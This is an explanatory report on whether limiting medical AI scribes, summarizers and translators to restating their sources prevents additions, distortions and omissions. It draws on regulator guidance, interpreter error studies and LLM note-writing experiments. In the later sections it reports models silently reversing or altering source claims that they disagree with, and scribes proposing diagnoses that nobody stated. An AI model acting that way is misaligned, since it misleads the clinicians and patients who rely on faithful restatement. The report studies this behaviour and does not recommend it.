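# Can restricting an AI to summarizing and translating prevent unfaithful content?

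## What the restriction asks for and how a restatement can fail

A restate-only restriction is a rule that an AI system may only convey what its source says, in shorter form or in another language. In medicine, the source might be a recorded consultation, a patient's chart or discharge instructions. Professional medical interpreters work under much the same rule, which forbids them to add or omit anything.

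Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and write their output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Other products summarize charts that are too long to read. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists three of these: a summarizer built into Epic's records software, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. Translation systems put instructions into the patient's language.

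Hospitals want these tools because paperwork takes up so much of the working day. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which desk work takes nearly half of clinicians' time. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports that one hospital patient in five arrives with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick*. The restriction also makes the tools look safe, because they are asked only to pass on judgments the doctor has already made, not to diagnose or advise.

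The restriction also spares developers much regulation. Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), does not class an AI scribe as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it only to transcribe or summarize a consultation, but does if the scribe suggests diagnoses (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) likewise exempts scribes that record, transcribe and translate "without adding new clinical content".

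Regulators differ on when to apply medical device rules to summarizing software. In April 2025, NHS England's guidance held that generative summarizing "likely would qualify as a medical device", as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is looser. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as the recommendation is based on clinical guidelines and a professional finalizes the draft. A product described as producing a "summary" can therefore be designed to give advice.

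### A limit on the task and a limit on the output

The British and Australian exemptions depend on what the manufacturer intends, so they limit the task people set the system. Limiting the task does not by itself limit which sentences the system can produce.

The MHRA gives the example of two scribes that summarize consultations and are identical in function. One manufacturer advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", which makes it a medical device. The other makes no such claim, so its scribe is not a device, even though the software could produce the same sentences in both cases.

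The MHRA warns that a generative product may sometimes act outside its intended purpose, for instance by producing hallucinated information (content the system made up). It says such outputs do not in themselves create a new intended purpose, so the regulator still counts a summarizer that invents a diagnosis as a summarizer. It does expect manufacturers to design against such outputs.

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its advisers, gives a hypothetical example in which a product meant to summarize a patient's conversation with a professional might hallucinate a diagnosis that neither of them raised. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* makes the general point that "the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the LLM's output". There is also limited evidence from practice.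 According to *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP), the TGA reviewed the Australian market and found that developers described their scribes as summarizers, while users reported that the scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had stated. These user reports come without a count and do not distinguish model errors from features that developers built in.

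The gap exists because an LLM picks each token using both the source and the patterns it absorbed in training. The instruction to summarize makes some continuations much likelier than others, but the model can still produce any word in its vocabulary. In the MHRA's example of software that reproduces a printed medical text in digital form, the two limits nearly coincide because the software can only copy what is on the page. The MHRA treats a summarizer of clinical meetings as a similar case, which is fair for its purpose but not for its output. Only measurement can show whether a stricter instruction, such as a prompt that forbids additions, helps.

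### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. Usually a sentence is both or neither, but *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example of a summary that was factual but unfaithful. A news article reported what "Mr Juncker" had told the European Parliament about asylum seekers, and the model's summary began "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name were correct, but neither appeared in the article.

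Such cases were common in that kind of summary. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 machine summaries of news. About 15.5% were true but had no support in the article. Another 14.8% had no support and were either false or couldn't be confirmed.

A summary can also be faithful to its source but false, as when it repeats a penicillin allergy that a patient's chart lists by mistake.

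Cao and colleagues regard true additions as often useful, since a reader may not know who Mr Juncker is, and for news that seems reasonable. A true addition still breaches a restate-only restriction, though, and in medicine there is good reason to enforce it. Suppose a chart lists metformin without giving the reason. A summary that reads "metformin for type 2 diabetes" will usually be right. But doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and the next reader will assume that a colleague diagnosed and recorded the diabetes, when in fact the model guessed it.

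### Additions and distortions

The usual vocabulary for unfaithful content comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a 2020 Google Research study by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues. They define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source does not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, while an intrinsic one misrepresents material that is in the source. This report uses the plainer words *addition* for the first and *distortion* for the second.

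One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was a distortion because it wrongly joined a person and an office that were both in the article. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which was an addition because the name Nigel did not appear in the article.

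Maynez and colleagues had four systems of the time summarize 500 BBC articles in a single sentence each, and gave every summary to three trained annotators. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word of it. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries were hallucinated; 63% to 72% contained additions (extrinsic hallucinations) and 17% to 20% contained distortions. Annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

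That last figure seems to conflict with the finding by Cao and colleagues that about half of the unsupported entities were true. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. Cao and colleagues judged each name or number separately, while the annotators for Maynez and colleagues judged the whole sentence, which a single false word could make false. The two groups also tested different models.

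The annotators also examined the sentences that BBC journalists had written for the same articles and found hallucinations in 76.9% of them. Each sentence was the introduction to its article and often contained facts that the rest of the article did not repeat, so the journalists were not making things up. The systems had learned to summarize by imitating such sentences, which means that about three in four of their training examples broke the restate-only rule. The systems' own hallucination rates are also dated and are not a sound estimate for a current LLM in a hospital. In a recent evaluation that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged only 5 hallucinations.

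The distinction between additions and distortions has lasted, and it matters because a system that makes fewer of one error can make more of the other. One of the four systems had a mechanism for copying words from the article, and it produced the fewest summaries with additions and the most with distortions.

### Why an omission needs a judgment

In the same 147 chart summaries, the clinicians flagged 46 omissions, about nine for every hallucination. Maynez and colleagues did not count omissions. Omissions are harder to count, and summarizing and translating differ in this respect.

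A translation should keep everything in the source, so any missing claim is an error. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check against the source, such as one drug dose or one symptom the patient denied. Someone who reads both languages can check the translation claim by claim.

A summary has to leave things out, and most of what it drops should be dropped. In the work on the summary quality instrument, the notes for a typical patient ran to about 2,970 words and the machine summary to about 330. An omission is therefore a source claim that the output should have kept but didn't, and someone has to judge which claims it should have kept.

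Lin and colleagues asked two questions about each sentence of the source: whether it belongs in the summary, and whether its content is there. Comparing the source with the summary can answer the second question but not the first, so they estimated what belongs from past practice, training a model on thousands of hospital stays to predict which sentences clinicians had reflected in their own summaries. They then showed two board-certified clinicians 250 candidate omissions from 25 machine-written summaries. At least one clinician judged 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71 of those. Neither had treated the patients, which may have widened the disagreement. Even so, a developer who promises a summary with no omissions has to specify whose judgment determines what counts as an omission.

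In the TGA's table of functions, a scribe that summarizes a patient's record stays outside device law if it works "without assessing its clinical significance". One of the TGA's examples, a scribe that drafts discharge summaries, adds the condition that the product "does not determine what is relevant" from the patient's record. The MHRA has an almost identical example without that condition. No summarizer of a long record can meet the condition on its own if it is read literally, because choosing what to keep is a decision about relevance. The condition could also be read more narrowly, since elsewhere the table rules out selection that serves to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. Under either reading, a system restricted to restating still makes clinical choices whenever it shortens something, and the restriction gives it no guidance on how to make them.

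### One instruction and three errors

Errors also differ in how they could affect a patient. An error is clinically consequential if, left uncorrected, it could change a diagnosis, a treatment or what a patient does. Participants in the MHRA workshop made this distinction when they separated a mistake about an allergy from other mistakes in a summary.

Take an invented discharge instruction:

> Take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day with food. Stop after five days. Go to the emergency department if your stools turn black.

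It contains a dose, a time limit and a warning sign. The warning sign is black stools, which can mean stomach bleeding, a known risk of ibuprofen. Each restatement below has one error.

| Error | Restatement | Clinically consequential? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Take 400 mg of ibuprofen, a common painkiller, three times a day with food. Stop after five days. Go to the emergency department if your stools turn black. | No. The added words are true and change nothing the patient does. |
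| Distortion | Take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day with food for at least five days. Go to the emergency department if your stools turn black. | Yes. The maximum has become a minimum, and longer use raises the risk of bleeding. |
| Omission | Take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day with food. Stop after five days. | Yes. A patient who is bleeding may stay at home. |

The type of error does not determine the entry in the last column. If the addition had been "you can keep taking your daily aspirin", it would have been dangerous for many patients, because taking the two drugs together makes bleeding more likely. A distortion that changed "three times a day" to "every eight hours" would hardly matter. The distorted version in the table is the hardest of the three to spot, because it keeps the correct drug and dose and the number five.

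Suppose a restatement dropped only "with food". That would be an error in a translation, though perhaps a small one, but two competent nurses might disagree about whether it is an error in a summary. The answer can depend on who will read the text. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* allows for this by separating pertinent omissions, which could directly affect a decision about care, from potentially pertinent ones, whose weight varies with the reader and the use. The missing warning about black stools is clearly pertinent on a sheet for the patient. It would matter much less in a letter to the family doctor, who knows that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding.

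## How often medical interpreters break the same rule

Medical interpreters were required to restate only what others said long before hospitals bought AI scribes, and researchers have recorded them at work and counted how often they break this rule. In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a professional body, sets the rule in its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005): an interpreter "renders all messages accurately and completely, without adding, omitting, or substituting". This includes remarks that seem redundant, irrelevant or rude. An interpreter who thinks a medical term will confuse the patient may ask the doctor to rephrase it, but may not substitute a simpler explanation unless the patient's language has no equivalent term.

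NCIHC has since revised the rule but kept the ban on additions and omissions. The new wording, in NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, asks for fidelity to the meaning of the original "without adding, omitting, distorting or substituting ideas". The revision loosens much else. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* tells interpreters to weigh the likely outcome of each decision and describes the code as "not a list of rigid rules to be blindly obeyed". InterpreterEd, a training provider, dates the new code's release to fall 2025, but NCIHC's website labels it a "Revision Draft" and mentions a final version to come.

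### Five kinds of error

Flores, Laws and colleagues (2003) made the best-known count in *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters*. They recorded 13 visits to a hospital's outpatient children's clinic, each with someone interpreting between Spanish and English, and sorted the errors in the transcripts into five types.

- An omission leaves out a word or phrase that somebody said. In one visit the interpreter never passed on a question about drug allergies.
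- False fluency is the use of a word that is wrong or does not exist in the language. A speaker with shaky Spanish might ask whether a child is *constipado*, meaning "constipated", when to a parent from Spain the word means that the child has a cold.
- A substitution puts one word or phrase in place of another. Glenn Flores gives an example in Physician's Weekly: tablespoons of medicine for teaspoons, which triples the dose.
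- An editorialization presents the interpreter's own view as if it were the speaker's. One interpreter told a mother not to answer personal questions.
- An addition puts in something nobody said. One mother heard that she should spread hydrocortisone cream over her child's entire body, when the doctor meant it only for a rash on the face.

The 13 visits contained 396 errors, an average of 31 per visit. Omissions made up 52% of them, false fluency 16%, substitutions 13%, editorializations 10% and additions 8%. The researchers judged that 63% of the errors could have clinical consequences.

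Some of the interpreters were hospital professionals. Others were ad hoc interpreters, people who spoke both languages and happened to be available, including nurses, social workers and an 11-year-old sibling. The ad hoc interpreters' errors were potentially consequential 77% of the time, compared with 53% for the professionals. These percentages depend on judgments about what an error might lead to, and the sample was small, at 13 visits to one clinic.

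### What training changes

Nine years later, Flores, Abreu and colleagues published a larger study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012). They analysed 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts and found 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit. They judged that 18% of the errors had potential clinical consequences. The table compares the three groups of visits. Its figures for omissions and false fluency come from a later review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*.

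| | Professional interpreter | Ad hoc interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of errors with potential consequences | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Share of errors that were omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Share of errors that were false fluency | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

By the measure in the second row, using an ad hoc interpreter was no better than having no interpreter. Professionals had much less trouble with false fluency, as expected of people who know both languages well. Omissions remained their most common error. The other three types, in which the interpreter adds or changes something, made up 44.5% of the professionals' errors, about twice their share of the ad hoc interpreters' errors. This is partly because a drop in false fluency raises the other types' shares, but people with good language skills can still produce plenty of unfaithful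 content.

Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, compared with 33 for those with less. Only 2% of the better-trained group's errors were potentially consequential, compared with 12% of the other group's. Years of experience made no significant difference. The overall figure for professionals is also 12%, because the better-trained interpreters made too few errors to change it much.

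Flores and colleagues conclude that hospitals should perhaps require 100 hours of training. The evidence is suggestive, since it rests on 20 visits and the study did not randomly assign interpreters to training. Better interpreters may also seek out more training. Either way, interpreters under the same professional rule differed widely in how well they followed it.

The two studies found similar numbers of errors per visit but very different severity. In the first, 63% of errors were potentially consequential, compared with 18% in the second. For professional interpreters, the shares were 53% and 12%. The clinics, interpreters and illnesses differed, and the raters may also have used different thresholds for calling an error potentially consequential. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them.

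### Where additions and omissions come from

Interpreters who know the patient have more to add. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters* examined 20 emergency department interviews in which relatives interpreted between Azeri-speaking patients and Persian-speaking staff. Relatives who lived with the patient made significantly more additions than those who did not, probably because they knew the patient's history and filled in what the patient had left unsaid. A language model that infers diabetes from a metformin entry similarly fills in something the record doesn't state.

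The relatives also made more omissions and additions when interpreting from patient to doctor, the direction in which symptoms are reported, than from doctor to patient.

Interpreters leave some things out because they forget them. In the usual method, an interpreter waits for the speaker to pause and then translates from memory everything just said. The review of interpreter services describes two studies in which interpreters worked remotely and spoke almost at the same time as the speaker. They made fewer errors than interpreters using the traditional methods, and the reviewers suggest this was because they had less to remember. Software that has the full text should make fewer omissions of this kind.

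Other omissions happen because the interpreter decides to shorten. In *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (2025), Ta, Yang and colleagues studied recordings of 27 primary care visits in Wisconsin. The Hmong are a people from Southeast Asia with a largely oral tradition, and the patients tended to describe pain by telling a story. The researchers found 93 such stories. A story could be as short as a patient saying that their back hurt at night until they got up and massaged it. Interpreters often summarized the stories and left parts out. A summary might include the pain score but omit what the pain stops the patient from doing.

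The patients also conveyed severity by stretching a word, repeating it or saying it louder. Ta and colleagues counted 1,131 emphatic uses of words describing pain. Interpreters often failed to convey the meaning of this emphasis in English, so a clinician could hear the right symptom without learning how bad it was or how much it worried the patient. An ambient scribe that drafts its note from the interpreter's English will leave the same information out of the chart.

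The study covers only four interpreters and gives no overall error rate, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But it does explain why the problem can persist. Each person in the room follows only half of the conversation, so they rarely notice an interpreter's errors. The researchers had to find the errors themselves, and three of the four researchers had grown up with Hmong as a heritage language.

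### Matching the two vocabularies

The interpreters' five types overlap with the three terms for unfaithful AI output, but they do not line up one to one.

| Interpreters' type | Closest term for AI output | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Omission | A phrase missing from a summary is an error only if it belonged there. |
| Addition | Addition | Some additions change an instruction that the speaker did give, which makes them distortions. |
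| Substitution | Distortion | Some summarization researchers count a replacement from outside the source as an addition. |
| Editorialization | Addition or distortion | The type depends on the interpreter's motive as well as on the words. |
| False fluency | Usually distortion | The type depends on language skill. A word the listener cannot understand works more like an omission. |

Interpreting researchers and AI researchers classify additions differently. Flores, Laws and colleagues described the interpreter in the hydrocortisone error as adding that the cream should go on the entire body. But the doctor had said where to put it, and the interpreter changed that, so in the vocabulary used for AI output it is a distortion. Maynez and colleagues counted the wrong first name in "Nigel Goldsmith" as an addition, while an interpreting researcher would call it a substitution.

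Editorialization is the hardest label to apply to an AI model, because a researcher has to decide that the interpreter was expressing a personal view, such as that a doctor's questions were too intrusive. If a model produced the same sentence, a reviewer could check it against the source and classify it as an unsupported or altered claim without deciding whether the model has views.

False fluency can also occur when a model translates, since it may choose a word that looks right but means something else. It has no real counterpart when a model summarizes English notes in English.

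### Errors per visit and errors per sentence

The figure of 31 errors per visit isn't directly comparable to the hallucination rates that Maynez and colleagues found in one-sentence summaries, because a visit is a long conversation. The 13 visits in the 2003 study filled 474 pages of transcript, so the 396 errors come to fewer than one per page. More than half of those errors were also omissions, which the summary rates exclude.

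Researchers can report different numbers for the same omission, depending on what they count. Suppose an interpreter translates nine sentences of a doctor's advice correctly and skips the tenth, "take one tablet twice a day for a week". A researcher who counts phrases might record the missing dose, frequency and duration as three omissions. One who counts sentences would record an error rate of 10%, and one who counts visits would record one visit with an error.

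*MockConf* (Javorský, Bojar and Yvon, 2025) measured errors by token in students' interpreting of speeches at mock conferences. Of the speakers' tokens, 13.3% fell in stretches where the interpreter had left out information, and about 4% of the interpreters' tokens fell in stretches that added some. One annotator marked stretches nearly twice as long as the others did, so a count of stretches would show fewer errors for the same amount of faulty speech. Two annotators who labelled the same recording reached only fair to moderate agreement on each token's label.

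The students' rates can't be used to estimate rates in hospitals, because the students were interpreting conference speeches and doing so while the speaker was talking. The difficulty with units applies to both settings. To compare people and machines fairly, researchers have to give both the same source and score them in the same way, as they have begun to do in work such as *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*.

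### Should an interpreter only pass words along?

Many interpreters and researchers dispute the assumption made so far, that an alteration is a failure. The strict rule treats the interpreter as a conduit, who passes words from one language to the other without adding or losing anything. *Interpreting in healthcare* (Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 publications on the ethics of trained medical interpreting. Of these, 101 discussed the conduit role, 58 discussed the interpreter as a cultural broker, who explains one side's customs or assumptions to the other, and 53 discussed the interpreter as an advocate for the patient. Most of the publications described a conflict between the conduit role and the other two.

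The critics mainly argue that an accurate rendering can still leave the listener uninformed. An interpreter interviewed for *Communication Skills of Medical Interpreters* (Ono and Yang, 2024) recalled a doctor's long explanation of the anaesthesia for an examination the next day. It became clear only at the end that the patient thought the doctor was talking about the anaesthesia for the main procedure. An interpreter acting only as a conduit would have had no reason to check whether the patient understood.

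Cultural differences can cause the same trouble. Bhalla and colleagues describe patients who believe that talking about death makes it more likely. If a doctor asks such a patient to plan for the end of life, a perfect translation may sound disrespectful or even threatening, so a broker would warn the doctor before translating.

Two studies looked for alterations that helped. One of them, *Alterations During Medical Interpretation of ICU Family Conferences That Interfere With or Enhance Communication* (Pham, Thornton and colleagues, 2008), examined meetings between intensive care staff and patients' families. According to Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), the study covered 10 meetings at hospitals in Washington state, all with state-certified interpreters. The interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages, or 55%. Of the alterations the researchers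 judged significant, 93% were likely to hinder the meeting's purpose and 7% to help it, for instance by clarifying information or offering emotional support.

In *Alterations in medical interpretation during routine primary care*, Jackson, Nguyen and Hu (2011) chose conditions that should have favoured the interpreters, who were trained and experienced and worked with patients the clinic already knew. They too found that some alterations helped.

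Defenders of strict accuracy can cite the same numbers, since harmful alterations outnumbered helpful ones by about 13 to 1 in the intensive care meetings. But the ratio is limited evidence because it includes both slips and deliberate choices. An interpreter forgetting half a sentence isn't evidence against deliberately explaining a term. The ratio does suggest that general permission to alter would be risky, since even certified interpreters made few helpful changes.

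Accuracy matters most when the exact wording is part of a test. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* describes dementia assessments that Swedish-speaking staff carried out through interpreters. In one, a clinician asked an Arabic-speaking patient a question from a depression questionnaire, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned it into a statement, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient answered "No", and the clinician recorded this as the answer to the original question. Changes like this sometimes made the conversation easier, but they often affected the assessment of the patient's cognition.

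Responsibility is another reason for strictness. A nurse-midwife told Ono and Yang that interpreters should not answer medical questions for clinicians, who cannot take responsibility for what the interpreters say. The clinicians in that study mostly wanted interpreters to convey what was said accurately, while the interpreters put more weight on empathy and on understanding the patient's situation. The study had only ten interviewees, all from the researchers' own network, so it illustrates this split but can't show how common it is.

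Much of the disagreement goes away if an interpreter can step in without altering what anyone said, which the 2005 standards already allow. An interpreter may point out that a patient who is fasting for religious reasons might not take a pill by mouth, or speak up when staff have overlooked a life-threatening allergy. The interpreter must do so openly, with words such as "I, the interpreter, did not understand", so that everyone knows who is talking, which they couldn't tell if the interpreter changed the translation instead.

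Some cases remain hard, such as one Bhalla and colleagues mention in which a doctor makes an insensitive remark, assuming the patient will not understand it. The 2005 standards require the interpreter to repeat it. Softening the remark might save the relationship between doctor and patient, but it would hide from the patient how the doctor talks about them.

Restricting an AI system to restating its source copies the strictest part of the interpreters' code but leaves out the provisions that accompany it. Read literally, the restriction forbids the system from asking what an unclear phrase meant or pointing out an allergy that everyone else has missed, because neither the question nor the warning is in the source.

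## What happens when a model is told to add nothing

The simplest way to restrict an LLM to restating a source is to write the restriction into the prompt, the instructions a developer sends along with the source. One prompt for drafting clinical notes included the warning "Every decision you take is life or death" and, in capital letters, a ban on additions.

### Why an instruction is a soft limit

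To choose each token, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. When the task is a summary, that probability has the form

p(next token | text so far, source, instruction)

where the bar means "given". Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, describe prompting in much the same way. The instruction is simply more text that shifts the probabilities, as the source does. It can't rule any token out, because in the standard design the model gives each token *i* a score *s* and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

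p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential of any finite score is greater than zero, so every token keeps some chance, however small.

What the model learned in training also affects the same scores. When a chart lists metformin without a reason, the model starts out likely to add the guess "for type 2 diabetes", because that phrase follows "metformin" in many medical texts. Suppose that telling the model to add nothing cuts the probability of this guess from 30% to 3% (invented figures). If the model chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 3 in 100 such summaries will still contain the guess.

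Developers can make the output less random by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so a continuation at 3% would disappear. But if a wrong guess started at 90% and the ban only lowered it to 60%, it would appear every time.

Adding source text to the prompt also shifts the probabilities. Jaaouine and King had six models summarize eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology under seven kinds of prompt. Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract in the prompt made the wording of the summaries closer to the abstract, even when the researchers picked the sentences at random. But they measured only overlap in words and meaning, which is a poor guide to faithfulness because a summary that drops the word "not" still overlaps almost perfectly.

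A prompt can make a model less likely to add content, but a hard limit has to be enforced outside the model. The bedside monitoring system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* uses both. Its prompt forbids new content, and a filter then rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The filter still lets through text that misinterprets a correct number.

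### Errors in 450 clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) carried out what they believe is the largest manual evaluation of LLM-written clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly using GPT-4 at a temperature of 0 to draft notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Between experiments they changed the prompt or the steps in the process.

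Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They called an error major if it was clinically consequential. The last two rows of the table show totals divided by 450.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
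| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is much more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were nine times as common, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 3.4 to 1. On average, there was one major hallucination in every five notes and nearly two major omissions in every three notes. Clinicians found about the same nine-to-one ratio of omissions to hallucinations in the 147 chart summaries that Lin and colleagues cite.

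The 1.47% hallucination rate is per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, roughly a third of notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes.

The totals include designs that the researchers tried and rejected, a set of notes that clinicians wrote and an experiment that started from a deliberately faulty note, so they don't describe any one product. All the authors worked for Tortus AI and used the prompts already in its product as their baseline.

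The researchers sorted the hallucinations into four types:

- 82 fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript
- 56 negations, which reversed a clinically relevant fact
- 33 contextual errors, which mixed up unrelated topics
- 20 causal errors, which gave a condition a cause that the transcript did not support

Fabrications and unsupported causes are additions, while negations and mixed-up topics are closer to distortions. Counted this way, 102 of the 191 hallucinations were additions and 89 were distortions. An instruction to add nothing doesn't directly address the distortions. Asgari and colleagues considered the negations, which contradicted what was said in the consultation, the most worrying type of hallucination. They appeared mostly in the plan section, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

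### Different results under the same ban

The prompts for Experiments 3 and 8 included the sentence "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT". The table gives the number of errors in 25 notes for these two experiments and for Experiment 5, which split the work into two steps.

| Experiment | Approach | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
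| 3 | Ban, with a basic template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | Same ban, with a detailed template and more style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | List the facts first, then write the note from the list | 25 | 47 | 188 |

Experiment 8 did better than Experiment 3 on every count in the table, but the ban can't explain the difference because both prompts contained it. The prompt for Experiment 8 had a fuller template and instructions to include important negations, preserve quantities and always record whether the patient had drug allergies. It also left out the life-or-death warning in Experiment 3 and the rule against linking conditions to causes that the doctor had not stated, so its ban was, if anything, weaker.

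Asgari and colleagues report a 75% fall in major hallucinations, but the counts are small, from four to one. Chance could explain that fall, since five tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is harder to put down to chance, although several of the omissions may have come from the same note.

Experiments 6 and 11 showed a similar pattern. In both, the model filled in a structured form using only information "strictly mentioned in the transcript". The prompt in Experiment 11 also had detailed writing rules and tighter instructions on headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. Telling the model what a note must contain seems to have prevented omissions that the ban on additions did not.

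The two-step method in Experiment 5 was meant to organize the clinical details precisely, but major hallucinations rose to 25 and minor ones to 29, from 5 in Experiment 3. One likely reason is that the model wrote the note from the list of facts and could no longer check it against the conversation, so any mistake in the list carried over.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of humans. They rely on an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions. Experiment 11 did better, with 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, while Experiment 8 had only slightly fewer omissions than the human notes, at 3.4. But for a fairer comparison, the researchers also had clinicians write notes from transcripts and scored them in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's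 and fewer omissions.

### When the source contradicts what the model learned

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of an instruction to add nothing by running the same task with and without it. The paper examines a hard case, in which the source makes a claim that the model has learned to treat as false or offensive.

The case matters in medicine because charts contain mistakes. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. If a chart says "daily" by mistake and a summarizer silently changes it to "weekly", the summary is correct, but the pharmacist who reads it won't learn that the chart contains an error.

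Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large research project, and the two documents in a pair were identical except for the claim. For example, one might say that babies should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Some pairs concerned health, science or social groups, others concerned plain facts and mathematics, and a control set covered contested questions on which a model should have no firm view.

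The researchers asked 22 models, some of which were different training stages of the same model, to summarize each document in one sentence. Another LLM judged whether the summary reported the claim as written. A summary still counted as faithful if it reported the claim and added a clearly separate disclaimer. Five people checked 100 of these judgments, and the majority agreed with the LLM every time on whether the summary was faithful.

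With a plain prompt, every model was at least 94% faithful to the documents it agreed with, and every model did worse on the others, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In a stricter prompt, the researchers then told 15 of the models to "report ONLY what the document states", without adding their own knowledge, opinion or judgment. The table shows how often some of these models were faithful to documents they disagreed with.

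| Model | Plain prompt | Strict prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% | +13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | +8.8 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% | −6.6 |

The median change across the 15 models was a gain of 8.8 points. Zahraei and colleagues say the strict prompt made five models worse, but their results show that four got worse and one did not change. They conclude that prompting does not solve the problem, which is right if solving it means removing the gap. Still, adding one sentence to the prompt eliminated more than three-quarters of GPT-4o's unfaithful summaries.

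The researchers also give two examples in which GPT-4o reversed the document's claim despite the strict prompt. One document stated that nuclear radiation always kills immediately at any dose, and the summary said that experts had found evidence refuting this. Such reversals are the most dangerous failure because someone reading only the summary can't tell that the document said the opposite. They were rare under the strict prompt, which cut GPT-4o's reversals from 8.7% of summaries to 0.6% in the runs without a general system prompt.

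Gemma-3 12B did worse because of how the ban was worded. Under the plain prompt, it often reported an offensive claim about a social group and then added a separate note disagreeing with it. The strict prompt forbade such notes, and the model's faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A developer who wants a scribe to flag a suspicious dose should therefore give it a separate place for such notes, much as an interpreter may speak up openly in their own voice.

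The headline figures overstate the danger to patients in some ways. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's unfaithful responses were refusals, which a doctor would notice at once. These refusals were concentrated in claims about social groups, such as racist stereotypes, which rarely appear in a patient's chart. On false claims about health and science, the model was 87.5% faithful with the plain prompt and 85.6% with the strict one. GPT-4o was only 64.4% faithful on these claims with the plain prompt, but the strict prompt raised this to 91.3%.

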